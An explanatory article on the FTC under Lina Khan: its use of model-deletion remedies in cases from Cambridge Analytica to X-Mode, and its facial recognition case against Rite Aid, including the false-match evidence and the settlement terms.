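# Lina Khan's FTC on facial recognition and the deletion of AI models

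## What the FTC can do, and why Khan wanted models deleted

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency that enforces consumer protection law and, along with the Justice Department, competition law. Its commissioners, up to five in number, vote on whether to sue and on what terms to settle, and one of them serves as chair. Lina Khan was chair from June 2021 to January 2025. Under her, the agency barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, and it regularly ordered companies to destroy machine learning models built from data they had obtained or used unlawfully. FTC officials have called this kind of model deletion "algorithmic disgorgement", after the remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up unlawful gains.

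The FTC first ordered model deletion in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Two commissioners had also publicly supported it before Khan joined the agency, mostly arguing that lawbreakers should not keep their profits. Khan's argument was more about what the demand for training data would lead companies to do next.

### The agency's powers

The United States has no comprehensive privacy law, so the FTC's privacy cases rest largely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A company deceives consumers when it misleads them about something likely to affect their choices. If a photo app promises to delete users' pictures when they close their accounts but keeps the pictures, the FTC can prove deception by comparing the promise with what the company did.

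Unfairness does not depend on a broken promise, but it is harder to prove. Under the Act, the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or to competition must not outweigh the injury. An app that secretly records its users' voices to train speech software would easily meet the second condition, because people cannot avoid a recording they do not know about. The agency would still have to show that the recording caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury, and that the benefits of better speech software did not outweigh it.

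Khan's FTC leaned on unfairness deliberately. Khan, Levine and Nguyen, in *After Notice and Choice*, a 2025 article that she wrote with her former consumer protection director and her former chief technologist, describe an older approach in which companies published privacy notices and consumers supposedly chose whether to accept them. In their account the notices were dense and the companies collected vast amounts of data anyway. An unfairness charge gets around this problem, since disclosing a harmful practice does not by itself make it fair. (The three are describing their own record, and describe it favorably.)

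The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get parental consent before collecting data from a child under 13, and it lets the FTC seek civil penalties. The agency has much less power over ordinary Section 5 violations. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner who later headed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, complained in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) that the FTC could not seek penalties for even the most egregious deceptive data practices when it first discovered them, because it had never written its precedents into a formal rule.

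A company becomes liable for penalties once it violates an FTC order. In 2019 the maximum was $42,530 per violation, and the Justice Department had to bring the case. These penalties are a large part of why the FTC values consent orders, which are binding and which companies accept to settle cases, usually without admitting the allegations. According to Chopra, the commissioners had entered into "scores" of such settlements over deceptive handling of personal data by early 2021.

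Both sides have reasons to settle. The company avoids a trial and formal findings of fact. The agency avoids the risk that a judge will award less than the company has offered, and it has had little precedent to rely on in privacy cases. As of 2019, the government had never litigated a children's privacy case through to a penalty judgment. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, on that year's settlement with Google and YouTube, Chopra (2019) accepted that litigation was risky but thought his colleagues made too much of the risk. He argued that the commission tended to open with a low bid and then cite litigation risk as the reason for accepting a low figure. The two sides negotiate the terms of a consent order, so a judge may never have to decide whether the agency could have won them at trial.

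### Why a model outlives its data

For decades, the usual response to a data violation was a fine, perhaps an order to erase the data, and promises about future conduct. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a law review article, explains why these remedies became inadequate once companies began using data to train models.

Many modern models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units with a number called a weight attached to each connection between them. Training sets these weights. To teach a network to read handwritten numerals, a developer runs images of numerals through it, compares each guess with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough images, the weights settle at values that also work on new handwriting.

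A finished model uses its weights to make a guess about a new image. The training images determined those weights, but the model can run without the images. A company can therefore obey an order to erase every image and still use, copy or license the model.

The weights are also expensive to produce. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them, and Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Whoever holds the weights can largely reproduce what the model does without paying for the training again. An order that covers only the data can therefore leave the company with the more valuable asset.

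In practice, a model isn't always separate from its training data. Large models sometimes memorize pieces of that data and reproduce them word for word, or nearly so, which developers call regurgitation. Deleting the dataset then leaves some of it in the model's weights, so there is a privacy reason to delete the model even if the company never makes money from it. The commissioners who first pressed for model deletion based their argument on profit instead.

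### The argument Khan inherited

Chopra reached this position in stages. In July 2019 the FTC settled with Facebook for $5 billion over violations of an earlier privacy order, including false assurances that users would have to opt in to facial recognition. Chopra (2019) attacked the company's incentives in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*. Facebook earned its money from behavioral advertising, which uses people's past behavior to predict which ads will influence them, so every additional fact about a user was valuable to it. The settlement did not change that business. It required Facebook to document privacy risks but let the company judge which were acceptable. Chopra compared this to ordering carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of installing them. He did not yet object to Facebook's keeping the algorithms it had improved.

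Chopra raised that objection six weeks later, almost in passing, in the YouTube dissent. The FTC had alleged that YouTube collected data on young children without their parents' consent. To show that the fine was too small, Chopra estimated how much Google had gained, and he listed the items his estimate left out. One was the value that Google's predictive algorithm had gained from training on "ill-gotten data", which the settlement would leave in place. At that point he asked for a larger fine. He pointed to a 2012 case in which Google had paid $22.5 million on estimated gains of $4 million, and wanted a similar multiple.

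The dissent also makes a point about competition. A recommendation engine gets better at holding viewers the more data it has about them, so the unlawful data gave YouTube an advantage with children that a law-abiding rival could not have matched, and a fine does not remove that advantage.

By January 2021 the commission had changed course. Its settlement that month with Everalbum, a photo app company, required the company to delete facial recognition technology it had enhanced with improperly obtained photos. Chopra wrote that Everalbum would "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and called this "an important course correction". In a footnote he faulted both 2019 settlements, including Facebook's, for letting the companies keep their technology. Everalbum paid no penalty because this was a first offense, so deletion was the part of the order most likely to hurt the company.

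Rebecca Slaughter, another commissioner, turned the idea into a general principle in an article she co-wrote in 2021. She argued that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they develop with it. For legal authority, she relied on the commission's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", which is broad enough to cover the remedy but doesn't mention it. She also expected the remedy to deter companies thinking of training AI on illicit data, with the message "Not worth it", as Wilf-Townsend quotes her.

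How far that is true depends on the odds of detection. Suppose a model trained on unlawful data is worth $100 million to a company, the FTC has an even chance of catching the violation, and the fine is $20 million. If the company keeps the model either way, breaking the law is worth $90 million on average. If the FTC also takes the model, the average drops to $40 million. The company still comes out ahead, even before counting what it earned from the model during the investigation. On these numbers, deletion works better as an addition to Chopra's heavy penalties than as a replacement for them. That is a problem for the FTC, which often cannot impose penalties on a first offender.

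### Khan's argument

Khan's FTC kept the profit principle. Samuel Levine, her consumer protection director, said in May 2022 the deletion orders followed from the idea that "companies should not be able to profit from illegal data practices". Khan made her own fullest statements in early 2024, when generative AI had made training data far more sought after than in 2019.

At the FTC's summit on AI on January 25, 2024, Khan drew a lesson from the internet of the mid-2000s (FTC, 2024). She said a promising set of technologies had ended with a handful of firms controlling services that people could hardly do without, using business models that "came at the expense of our privacy and security". She spoke of learning from "these missteps" and said the FTC was using the full scope of its authority to keep them from happening again.

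Khan then said that behavioral advertising had fueled "the endless collection of user data" and that model training was "emerging as another feature that could further incentivize surveillance". Chopra had described the same mechanism at Facebook and YouTube, where collecting more data helps the company target its ads. An AI company collects more data so that its model makes fewer errors.

Khan was right to say only that training AI models "could" lead companies to watch people more closely. She named no company that had done so. The closest evidence is probably YouTube, whose recommendation engine learned from children's viewing. But YouTube also sold advertising against that viewing, so it is hard to say how much of the data collection each motive explains. Her prediction is plausible and draws on one industry's history.

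Khan also argued that existing law already covers all this. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," she said in April 2023 at a joint event with other federal enforcers, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *FTC Chair Lina Khan says she will 'not hesitate to crack down'*. In 2024, she gave the example of a company that collects data for one purpose and later wants to train AI on it. She said the company should actively notify its customers, not quietly rewrite its terms of service. She kept making the argument after she left office. *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026) is an interview about an op-ed in which she urged the use of current law against the AI giants.

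This reading of Section 5 seems right, because the ban on deception has no exception for any technology. But a company can be subject to the law and still owe only a fine for breaking it. To justify deleting the model itself, Khan needed a claim about remedies. At the summit she said that "our remedies will continue to focus on deleting the models themselves", in addition to the unlawfully collected data. In the firmer written version that the FTC published, the remedies will "continue requiring" companies to delete models trained on unlawfully acquired data, and the notes cite the Rite Aid order and orders against two location data brokers, X-Mode and InMarket, as examples.

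Khan was speaking for the FTC as it was then. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, but he added that the agency had not ruled out any option.

A month after the summit, Khan spoke at RemedyFest, a Washington event for start-up founders and policy people. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), she did not repeat the pledge to delete models but said more about what makes a good remedy. She wanted "easily administrable remedies with bright-line rules" on how companies develop and use what goes into AI. She said some data, "particularly people's sensitive health, geolocation, and browsing data", was "simply off the table for model-training". On competition, she said a remedy should restore the competition the violation had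 destroyed and should not leave a company with the data advantages it got by breaking the law. This is close to Chopra's point about YouTube's rivals.

An order to delete every model made from certain data is easier to enforce than an order to assess and document risk, like the one in the Facebook settlement. A risk-assessment order leaves the agency arguing for years about whether the assessment was good enough. To enforce a deletion order, the agency only has to find out whether such a model exists and whether the company destroyed it. Critics later objected that the deletion rule applies regardless of how much the data contributed to the model.

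Khan's "off the table" is a different kind of rule from model deletion, though she moved between the two without saying so. Deletion is a response to how a company got or used its data, so a model built on lawfully obtained health records would survive. A list of forbidden data types applies in advance and, on its face, would rule out that model too. The cases behind her list also had little to do with training. The Record's *FTC’s Khan warns tech industry that agency will strictly enforce AI data* connected the speech to recent settlements with the antivirus company Avast, which paid $16.5 million over the sale of browsing data, with two brokers that had sold location data, and with the counseling service BetterHelp, which paid $7.8 million over sharing mental health information for advertising. Each consent order bound only the company that signed it, so for everyone else Khan's list was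 a warning about what the FTC would probably do.

In January she gave an even looser example. To illustrate data that companies could not use for training, she cited the ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition, but the ban governs what the pharmacy chain may run in its stores. Her reason was that the company's "reckless application of the technology" had led to innocent people being accused of shoplifting. That is a claim about injury to shoppers, which the FTC had to be ready to support with evidence under the unfairness test.

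## Proving harm from facial recognition: the Rite Aid case

The FTC sued Rite Aid on December 19, 2023, and filed a proposed settlement with the complaint, so no court tested the evidence. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The complaint is still detailed, because much of it draws on the company's own alert logs, training materials and internal presentations. Most of its figures cover December 2019 to July 2020, the last eight months of a program that began in October 2012.

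### From enrollment to match alert

Rite Aid got its facial recognition technology from two outside vendors in succession and used it to keep suspected shoplifters and other "persons of interest" out of its stores. Each entry in its watchlist, called an enrollment, held a picture of a person and, where Rite Aid knew them, the person's name, year of birth and alleged misconduct. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) said that many pictures came from security cameras, the facial recognition cameras or employees' phones. Some employees photographed a driver's license or a video monitor. Rite Aid trained its store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The company generally kept their pictures indefinitely.

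Cameras in the stores were set up to photograph everyone who came in. Software of this kind usually turns a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the list for each face on a watchlist. Rite Aid's system gave each comparison a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, store employees received a match alert on their work phones. Lowering such a threshold catches more of the people on the watchlist but also flags more strangers who look like them.

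The alert usually showed the two pictures side by side with an instruction. For most enrollments the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the shopper to leave and calling the police if the shopper refused. A milder instruction was to observe the person and provide customer service, and the most serious was to call 911. Employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct. But the alert generally left out the confidence score, so they could not tell whether a match had barely passed the threshold or was much stronger.

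### How rare errors add up

A system like this can make very few mistakes per comparison and still wrongly flag many people. Suppose a chain has 20,000 people on its watchlist, and its software wrongly declares a match once in every 10 million comparisons between different people. Because the software checks every shopper against everyone on the watchlist, a store with 1,000 shoppers a day makes 20 million comparisons daily. That produces about two false matches a day in one store, and 400 a day across 200 stores.

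Now suppose someone on the watchlist visits the store once every five days, and the software never misses them. Over ten days the store gets two correct alerts and 20 false ones, so about 91% of its alerts point to the wrong person. Any one shopper still has only a 1 in 500 chance of triggering a false alert on a given visit, so the system could look very accurate in a demonstration with a few dozen volunteers.

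If the store checked shoppers against only the 200 people enrolled nearby, it would get one false positive every 50 days. That smaller list would still include most returning shoplifters if they mostly return to stores near where they live. But Rite Aid's enrollments set off alerts all over the country. According to the FTC, in eight months the system sent more than 5,000 alerts at stores over 100 miles from the one that had created the enrollment.

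A distant alert might be correct, since people travel. The FTC had stronger evidence in more than 2,000 alerts that came within a short time of another alert for the same enrollment far away. One person could not plausibly have been in both places, so at least one of the alerts had to be wrong.

The invented example also assumes that every enrollment is equally likely to cause an error. But at Rite Aid, a single enrollment set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Employees acted on those alerts several times, including by asking shoppers to leave.

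### The five alleged failures

The FTC charged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent foreseeable harm. The charge had five parts: risk assessment, accuracy testing, image quality, training, and monitoring.

After the pilot, an internal presentation in favor of expansion listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". It did not mention that employees might throw out innocent customers or call the police on them, though Rite Aid had instructed them to do both when the system matched someone.

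Rite Aid did not ask its first vendor for accuracy test results, or its second vendor when it later switched. The first vendor's contract disclaimed responsibility for "any false identification or misidentification", and the second vendor's alerts described each match as only "probable". These warnings should have led Rite Aid to run its own tests. It ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure the false positive rate.

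Rite Aid had sensible rules for enrollment pictures, requiring even lighting, both ears visible, a neutral expression and no glasses, but employees regularly enrolled pictures that broke them. One employee told a vendor that most of the images from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because so many incidents happened at night, when the cameras worked worst. An executive complained that one enrollment, which carried an instruction to contact the police, had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day it was uploaded.

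Company policy called for one to two hours of training, but Rite Aid rarely checked that employees had received it. The training materials mostly covered how to use the website and app, and included little or nothing about false positives. Employees were meant to check a match by calling out the enrolled person's name, yet by July 2020 most enrollments had no name. Employees recorded thousands of cases of asking someone to leave because of a nameless enrollment. When the instructions with an alert were only to observe a shopper or offer customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

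The fifth failure was in monitoring, which makes the other failures hard to measure. The first vendor's system had no way to record whether an alert was right. The second let employees mark a "Bad Match", and Rite Aid's policy required them to record an outcome for every alert, but they did so for only about a third. In May 2020, employees in the Bronx uploaded a picture that caused over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all alerts in that period. More than 99% of the alerts for this picture came from in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, and every recorded outcome was a bad match, but the enrollment stayed active.

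No one can work out an overall false positive rate from records like these, and the FTC did not offer one. It had thousands of recorded false positives, the geographic evidence, and the fact that Rite Aid had never tried to measure the rate. That was probably enough to support a charge of failing to take reasonable care, but it would be much weaker evidence that facial recognition fails at some particular rate in shops generally.

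### Unequal exposure and unequal error

About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in plurality-White areas, where White people were the largest single racial or ethnic group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in plurality non-White areas. A store in a plurality non-White area was therefore about six times as likely to have the system. For example, if Rite Aid had 1,000 stores and 100 of them had the system, it would be in 60 of the 200 stores in plurality non-White areas (30%) and 40 of the 800 in plurality-White areas (5%).

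The FTC said Rite Aid had favored "urban" areas and stores along public transport routes without considering whom this would affect. It did not allege that the company chose stores by race. The sixfold difference concerns who was exposed to the system, and would exist even if the software made no errors.

The FTC had to rely on indirect evidence of how errors varied by race and sex, since Rite Aid had never tested accuracy by either. Alerts in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores than alerts in plurality-White areas. Alerts for enrollments with typically feminine names were also significantly more likely to have low scores. Low-scoring alerts were more often false. The FTC did not say how large these differences were. It also named Latino shoppers among those most at risk, but the Rite Aid data it cited for them covered store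 locations rather than confidence scores.

One incident shows that employees' judgment gave little protection against false alerts. The system matched a Black woman to an enrollment that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realized the alert was wrong.

### The injury

Under the unfairness test, the FTC had to connect all this to substantial injury. It alleged that employees had followed shoppers around stores, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or employers, and stopped them from buying medicine. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false positive. Her mother told the company that she had missed work because the girl was so distraught.

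Shoppers could hardly have avoided the system, because Rite Aid did not tell them about it and instructed employees not to reveal it to customers or the press. The FTC said much less about benefits. It asserted that they did not outweigh the harm, but did not estimate how much theft the system had prevented. A court would probably have wanted more evidence on that point, although it is hard to see what benefit came from the bad matches themselves.

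### What the order required

The FTC accused Rite Aid of using the pictures unfairly but did not allege that taking them was itself unlawful. Chopra's argument about profiting from ill-gotten data therefore doesn't fit this case very well, yet the order still required Rite Aid to delete pictures and models.

A federal judge entered the settlement on February 26, 2024, and the FTC issued an administrative order, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, on March 5. The order barred Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in any store or pharmacy or on any online retail platform, whether directly or through an intermediary. It still allowed ordinary security cameras. It also allowed facial recognition for identifying employees at work, or for direct medical care, as long as the person had expressly consented.

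Rite Aid had 45 days to destroy all photos and videos of consumers that it had used or collected in running the system, along with any "data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from them. It also had to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

The vendors had supplied the software, so deleting Rite Aid's own files might leave copies, or models built from them, elsewhere. The order gave Rite Aid 60 days to identify the third parties that had received the material. The company had to send them the complaint and the order, instruct them to delete the material and anything derived from it, and demand written confirmation. Government bodies were exempt, so a police department could keep any pictures it had received. The complaint does not say whether either vendor had used Rite Aid's pictures to improve its software, so it is unclear whether the clause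 on models covered anything of value.

The order lasts 20 years. It puts conditions on other automated biometric security systems, such as ones that recognize voices or ways of walking, and on facial recognition after the ban ends. Before using one, Rite Aid would have to test it under realistic conditions on people who had agreed to take part. It would have to measure the error rate, check for differences by race, sex, age and disability, and repeat the tests every year. It could not use the system without sound scientific evidence that the results were likely to be accurate.

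Several other duties address specific failures alleged in the complaint. At least once a month, Rite Aid would have to review its watchlist and remove any image linked to two or more wrong results. The first such review would have removed the Bronx enrollment if employees had recorded the bad matches, which the order also requires. The company would also have to post notices in its stores and write to people when it enrolled them or took potentially harmful action against them, with exceptions for safety. Rite Aid would have seven days to acknowledge a complaint and another 30 to answer it. The order provides no money for the shoppers whom employees had falsely accused.

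### Rite Aid's reply and the advocates' response

Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations. According to The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*, the company described the system as a "pilot program" in a "limited" number of stores and said it had ended the program more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating its use of the technology.

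The point about numbers has some merit. The FTC said that 130-odd stores were a majority of those using the system, which puts the total below about 280, and the chain still had about 2,000 stores in 2023. But a program that ran for almost eight years is hard to call a pilot, and the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had expanded the system after an earlier, smaller pilot. The early end date is a better argument against the ban than against the charge, because it suggests that Rite Aid might not have gone back to facial recognition anyway but doesn't undo the harm to people already accused.

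All three sitting commissioners, Khan, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, voted for the settlement. Bedoya wrote separately that the order was "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like". The order bound only Rite Aid, so his statement was advice to the rest of the industry.

Privacy groups mostly welcomed the case. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told The Record that it was "groundbreaking". His colleague Ben Winters was more guarded in EPIC's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023), saying the agency could "only take it case by case" and the country needed legislation. In *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition* (2023), the digital rights group Fight for the Future wanted journalists to ask other retailers whether they would change course. Its director, Evan Greer, thought the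 New York arena Madison Square Garden had used the technology in ways that seemed "perhaps even more egregious".

### The 2023 policy statement and IntelliVision

In May 2023, seven months before it sued Rite Aid, the FTC adopted a policy statement on biometric information, which covers data such as face images, fingerprints and voice recordings. Kelley Drye's *FTC Adopts Policy Statement on Biometric Data* lists practices the FTC said it would scrutinize, including failing to assess foreseeable harms before collecting the data, failing to deal promptly with known risks, and collecting the data secretly. The FTC also named failing to monitor the technology once it was in use. These practices overlap closely with those in the Rite Aid complaint.

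Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition almost three years before the policy statement came out, so the statement could not have warned it. The FTC also could not have enforced the statement as a rule. Steptoe's *FTC Policy Statement on Use of Biometric Information Technology Lays the Groundwork* points out that such statements lack the force of law and only give the agency's interpretation of Section 5. The FTC applied that interpretation in its complaint against Rite Aid, but the case settled, so no judge ruled on it.

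In December 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software. IntelliVision had advertised its software as having zero gender or racial bias and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and the FTC alleged that it had no evidence for either claim. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The settlement, which the FTC made final in January 2025, prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting how well its software works, including on people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones.

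This was a deception case, so it was much easier to prove. The FTC could compare the company's advertising with its evidence, without having to find any shopper the software had misidentified. The agency would have struggled to bring a similar case against Rite Aid's two vendors on the facts in the complaint, because both had warned in writing that their matches might be wrong.

### What is left of the ban

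The five-year ban would have run until about March 2029, but Rite Aid, already in bankruptcy when it settled, filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October. The ban therefore applied to working stores for about 19 months. Rite Aid had already stopped using the technology in 2020.

In January 2026 the FTC still listed the ban on its page for the case. The order also covers Rite Aid's "successors and assigns", so it could bind a company that took over the business itself. A rival pharmacy that bought only prescription records or a vacant store would have a good argument that it was neither a successor nor an assign.

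Other retailers using facial recognition in 2026 face the same general ban on unfair practices that Rite Aid did, but the commission that enforces it has changed. On August 7, 2026, the FTC announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. Such claims allege that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* goes further and argues that Section 5 does not cover discrimination of any kind. The FTC adopted the statement in a 2-0 vote that also approved changes to the obligations that earlier settlements had placed on two car dealership groups and a person once associated with a third.

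Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* called the Rite Aid case the first FTC action under Section 5 based on alleged algorithmic bias. But the 2026 statement, which reviews the earlier commission's unfair discrimination cases, does not mention Rite Aid. The omission makes sense because the FTC charged Rite Aid with carelessly exposing customers to false accusations, a charge that applies whatever the customer's race. The FTC could bring the same charge today over the search of the 11-year-old girl. It would probably leave out the comparison of store locations, and a new order would be less likely to require testing whether error rates differ by race.

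## Writing and carrying out a deletion order: Kurbo and similar cases

Khan's FTC first ordered model deletion in March 2022, almost two years before the Rite Aid order, in a case about Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. The government never alleged that the app's owners had trained a model on the children's data.

### The Kurbo case

Kurbo opened in April 2014 as a weight-management service for children aged eight and up, teenagers and families. Users recorded what they ate, and the app sorted the foods by traffic-light color, with desserts in red and fruit in green. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, bought Kurbo in August 2018 and relaunched the app a year later. By February 2020 more than 279,500 people had used the service, including at least 18,600 whose entered age was under 13. These figures come from the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil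 Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), which the department filed after the FTC referred the case.

The true number of young children was probably higher, because the app made it easy for them to lie about their age. Until at least September 2019, the sign-up screen let people register either as a parent signing up a child or as a user who was "at least 13". A ten-year-old who claimed to be at least 13 and typed in a false birthdate could enter a name, email address, height, weight, meals and exercise. Hundreds of users later corrected their ages to under 13 and kept their access. The companies began deactivating such accounts only after FTC staff contacted them.

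COPPA also requires a company to notify parents directly and get their consent. The app gave parents no notice until November 2019, when it added one behind a series of links that they could ignore. It later made users tick a box to agree, but until August 2021 the companies did not check that the person ticking it was a parent. Parents who paid for coaching through the website gave credit card details, which the law accepts as a form of consent, but the government argued that this consent was invalid because the notice left out some of the data that Kurbo collected. Until August 2021 the companies also kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it.

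The maximum penalty was $43,792 per violation, and each collection of a child's data counted as a separate violation. With just one violation for each of the 18,600 known children, the maximum penalty would have been about $815 million. WW and Kurbo settled for $1.5 million, or about $81 per child. NutritionInsight's *Weight watching for children* (2022) reports that Michael Colosi, a Kurbo executive, said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing and that Kurbo had never sold data to third parties.

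A federal court approved the order on March 3, 2022. It gave the companies 30 days to get parents' consent for the data they already held or delete it. In future, they could keep a child's data for no more than a year after the child last used the app. They had 90 days to destroy any affected work product, meaning models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data, and to confirm this under penalty of perjury. In a statement the Department of Justice published, Khan said the companies had to pay for breaking the law, give up the "ill-gotten" data and destroy any algorithms made from it.

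The Kurbo order was the first to require model deletion in a COPPA case, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* noted. Earlier COPPA settlements had barred companies from benefiting from data they collected unlawfully, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Under that wording, a company could argue that running an old model didn't count as a benefit, but the Kurbo order left much less room for that argument.

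It is unclear whether Kurbo had any algorithms to destroy. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) that the complaint did not allege that Kurbo had trained or used algorithms with the data, and that no one had identified any affected work product. The app calculated each child's body mass index, but with a standard formula that Kurbo did not develop from children's data. The order would have covered a program trained on children's food diaries to predict who would soon quit.

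Davis Wright Tremaine saw the clause as a punishment for something the companies might have done with the data, beyond the violation the government alleged. But a company with no such model loses only the cost of searching its systems. The clause also lets the FTC settle without first finding every model. The drawback is that the public cannot tell whether the Kurbo order destroyed a valuable product or nothing.

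### What the orders covered

The FTC had written its first deletion clause without negotiation. Cambridge Analytica did not oppose the agency's motion for a decision, so the FTC issued its *Final Order* of November 2019 without a settlement. The company had 10 days from the order's effective date to delete the Facebook data it had harvested and everything made from it. But the company had closed in 2018, and The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in ‘deceptive practices’ with Facebook data mining* called the order's practical impact unclear.

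The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, which was still in business, uses the term "affected work product". Khan's FTC reused the term and later broadened it, as the wording collected by Wilf-Townsend shows.

| Case | Year of order | What the company had to delete besides the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Any information or work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came wholly or partly from the data |
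| Everalbum | 2021 | Models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with app users' biometric information |
| Kurbo | 2022 | Models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with children's personal information |
| Edmodo (school software) | 2023 | Models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with the unlawfully obtained information |
| Ring (home cameras) | 2023 | Models or algorithms developed wholly or partly from reviewing and annotating customers' videos, unless deletion was "technically infeasible" |
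| Avast (antivirus software) | 2024 | Models, algorithms or software based on the browsing data |
| X-Mode (location data) | 2024 | Models, algorithms or "derived data" developed wholly or partly from the location data |

The two location data brokers Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla received orders similar to X-Mode's in January 2025, the month Khan left office.

The words "derived data" matter a good deal for a broker. For example, a broker might use phone locations to list people who have visited a cancer clinic, then sell the list to advertisers. The list is neither a model nor an algorithm, so the broker could have kept it under Everalbum's definition, but the X-Mode definition covers it.

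Ring's exception for technical infeasibility is harder to interpret. A company can nearly always delete a file from its own servers, so the exception probably matters most where a model runs on devices in customers' homes or where engineers have built it into a larger system. A company might also invoke it for a model that is merely expensive to replace. That is not technical infeasibility, but without a court ruling the boundary depends on what the FTC will accept.

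### What the Alexa order did not require

Lists of model deletion cases often wrongly include Amazon's 2023 settlement over its Alexa voice assistant. The FTC alleged that Amazon had used children's voice recordings to train its speech recognition and had misled parents about deleting them. The order barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to create or improve its models but, as Wilf-Townsend points out, did not require it to destroy the models it had already trained on them.

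Suppose Amazon had trained a speech model in 2021 on recordings it should have deleted. Under the order, it could keep running that model but could not use the recordings to train a new version in 2024. It is unclear from the wording Wilf-Townsend quotes whether the 2024 version could start from the old model's weights.

The Alexa settlement is easily mistaken for a model deletion case because the FTC announced it alongside the settlement with Ring, which Amazon also owns and which did have to delete models. Commissioner Bedoya added to the impression by calling the Alexa case "a warning for every AI company sprinting to acquire more and more data". CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool*, a July 2023 article about model deletion, quoted him but counted Alexa separately from the five cases that involved "full model deletion". The FTC also appears not to have sought model deletion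 in its January 2025 case against the video game maker Cognosphere, even though it alleged that the company had collected some data unlawfully.

### Finding the data and the models

A company under a deletion order first has to find the data. In Everalbum, the best-documented case, the order gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to delete models and "face embeddings", the lists of numbers that the software computes from faces. Deleting the photos alone would not have been enough, because software can use an embedding to recognize a person after the company has erased the picture.

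The company then has to work out which models it developed with the data, which can be much harder. Suppose engineers trained Model A on a million photos, 50,000 of them unlawful. They then copied A's weights and trained the copy further on lawful photos to make Model B. They also used A to label a new set of lawful photos, and trained Model C from scratch on those labels. An order covering models developed "in whole or in part" with the unlawful photos clearly reaches A and almost certainly B, which began as a copy of A. Lawyers could argue either way about C, because it was trained on A's labels but never on the unlawful photos themselves.

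Carrying out a deletion order requires records of which data went into which model. Ben Winters of EPIC told CyberScoop that a company without such records would probably end up having to delete "an overinclusive set of data and of algorithms". That risk gives companies a reason to keep good records before the FTC investigates them, though a company with something to hide has an incentive to keep poor ones if it thinks the agency would then be unable to prove which data trained a model.

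### Deleting the copies

Deleting a model means deleting its weights wherever they are, including on backups, test machines and engineers' laptops. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points during training. A developer could lawfully restart from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on any unlawful data, but there would be few of these, because developers usually shuffle their training data and the unlawful photos would be spread through the whole run. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals similarly told CyberScoop that AI systems "are not designed to be rolled back to certain points in time".

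Other companies may have copies too. Cambridge Analytica had to give the FTC the name, address and phone number of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything made from it. Rite Aid later had to go further and tell recipients to delete what they held. The deletion clause in Everalbum's order contains neither requirement, although Everalbum's business was selling facial recognition to companies and governments.

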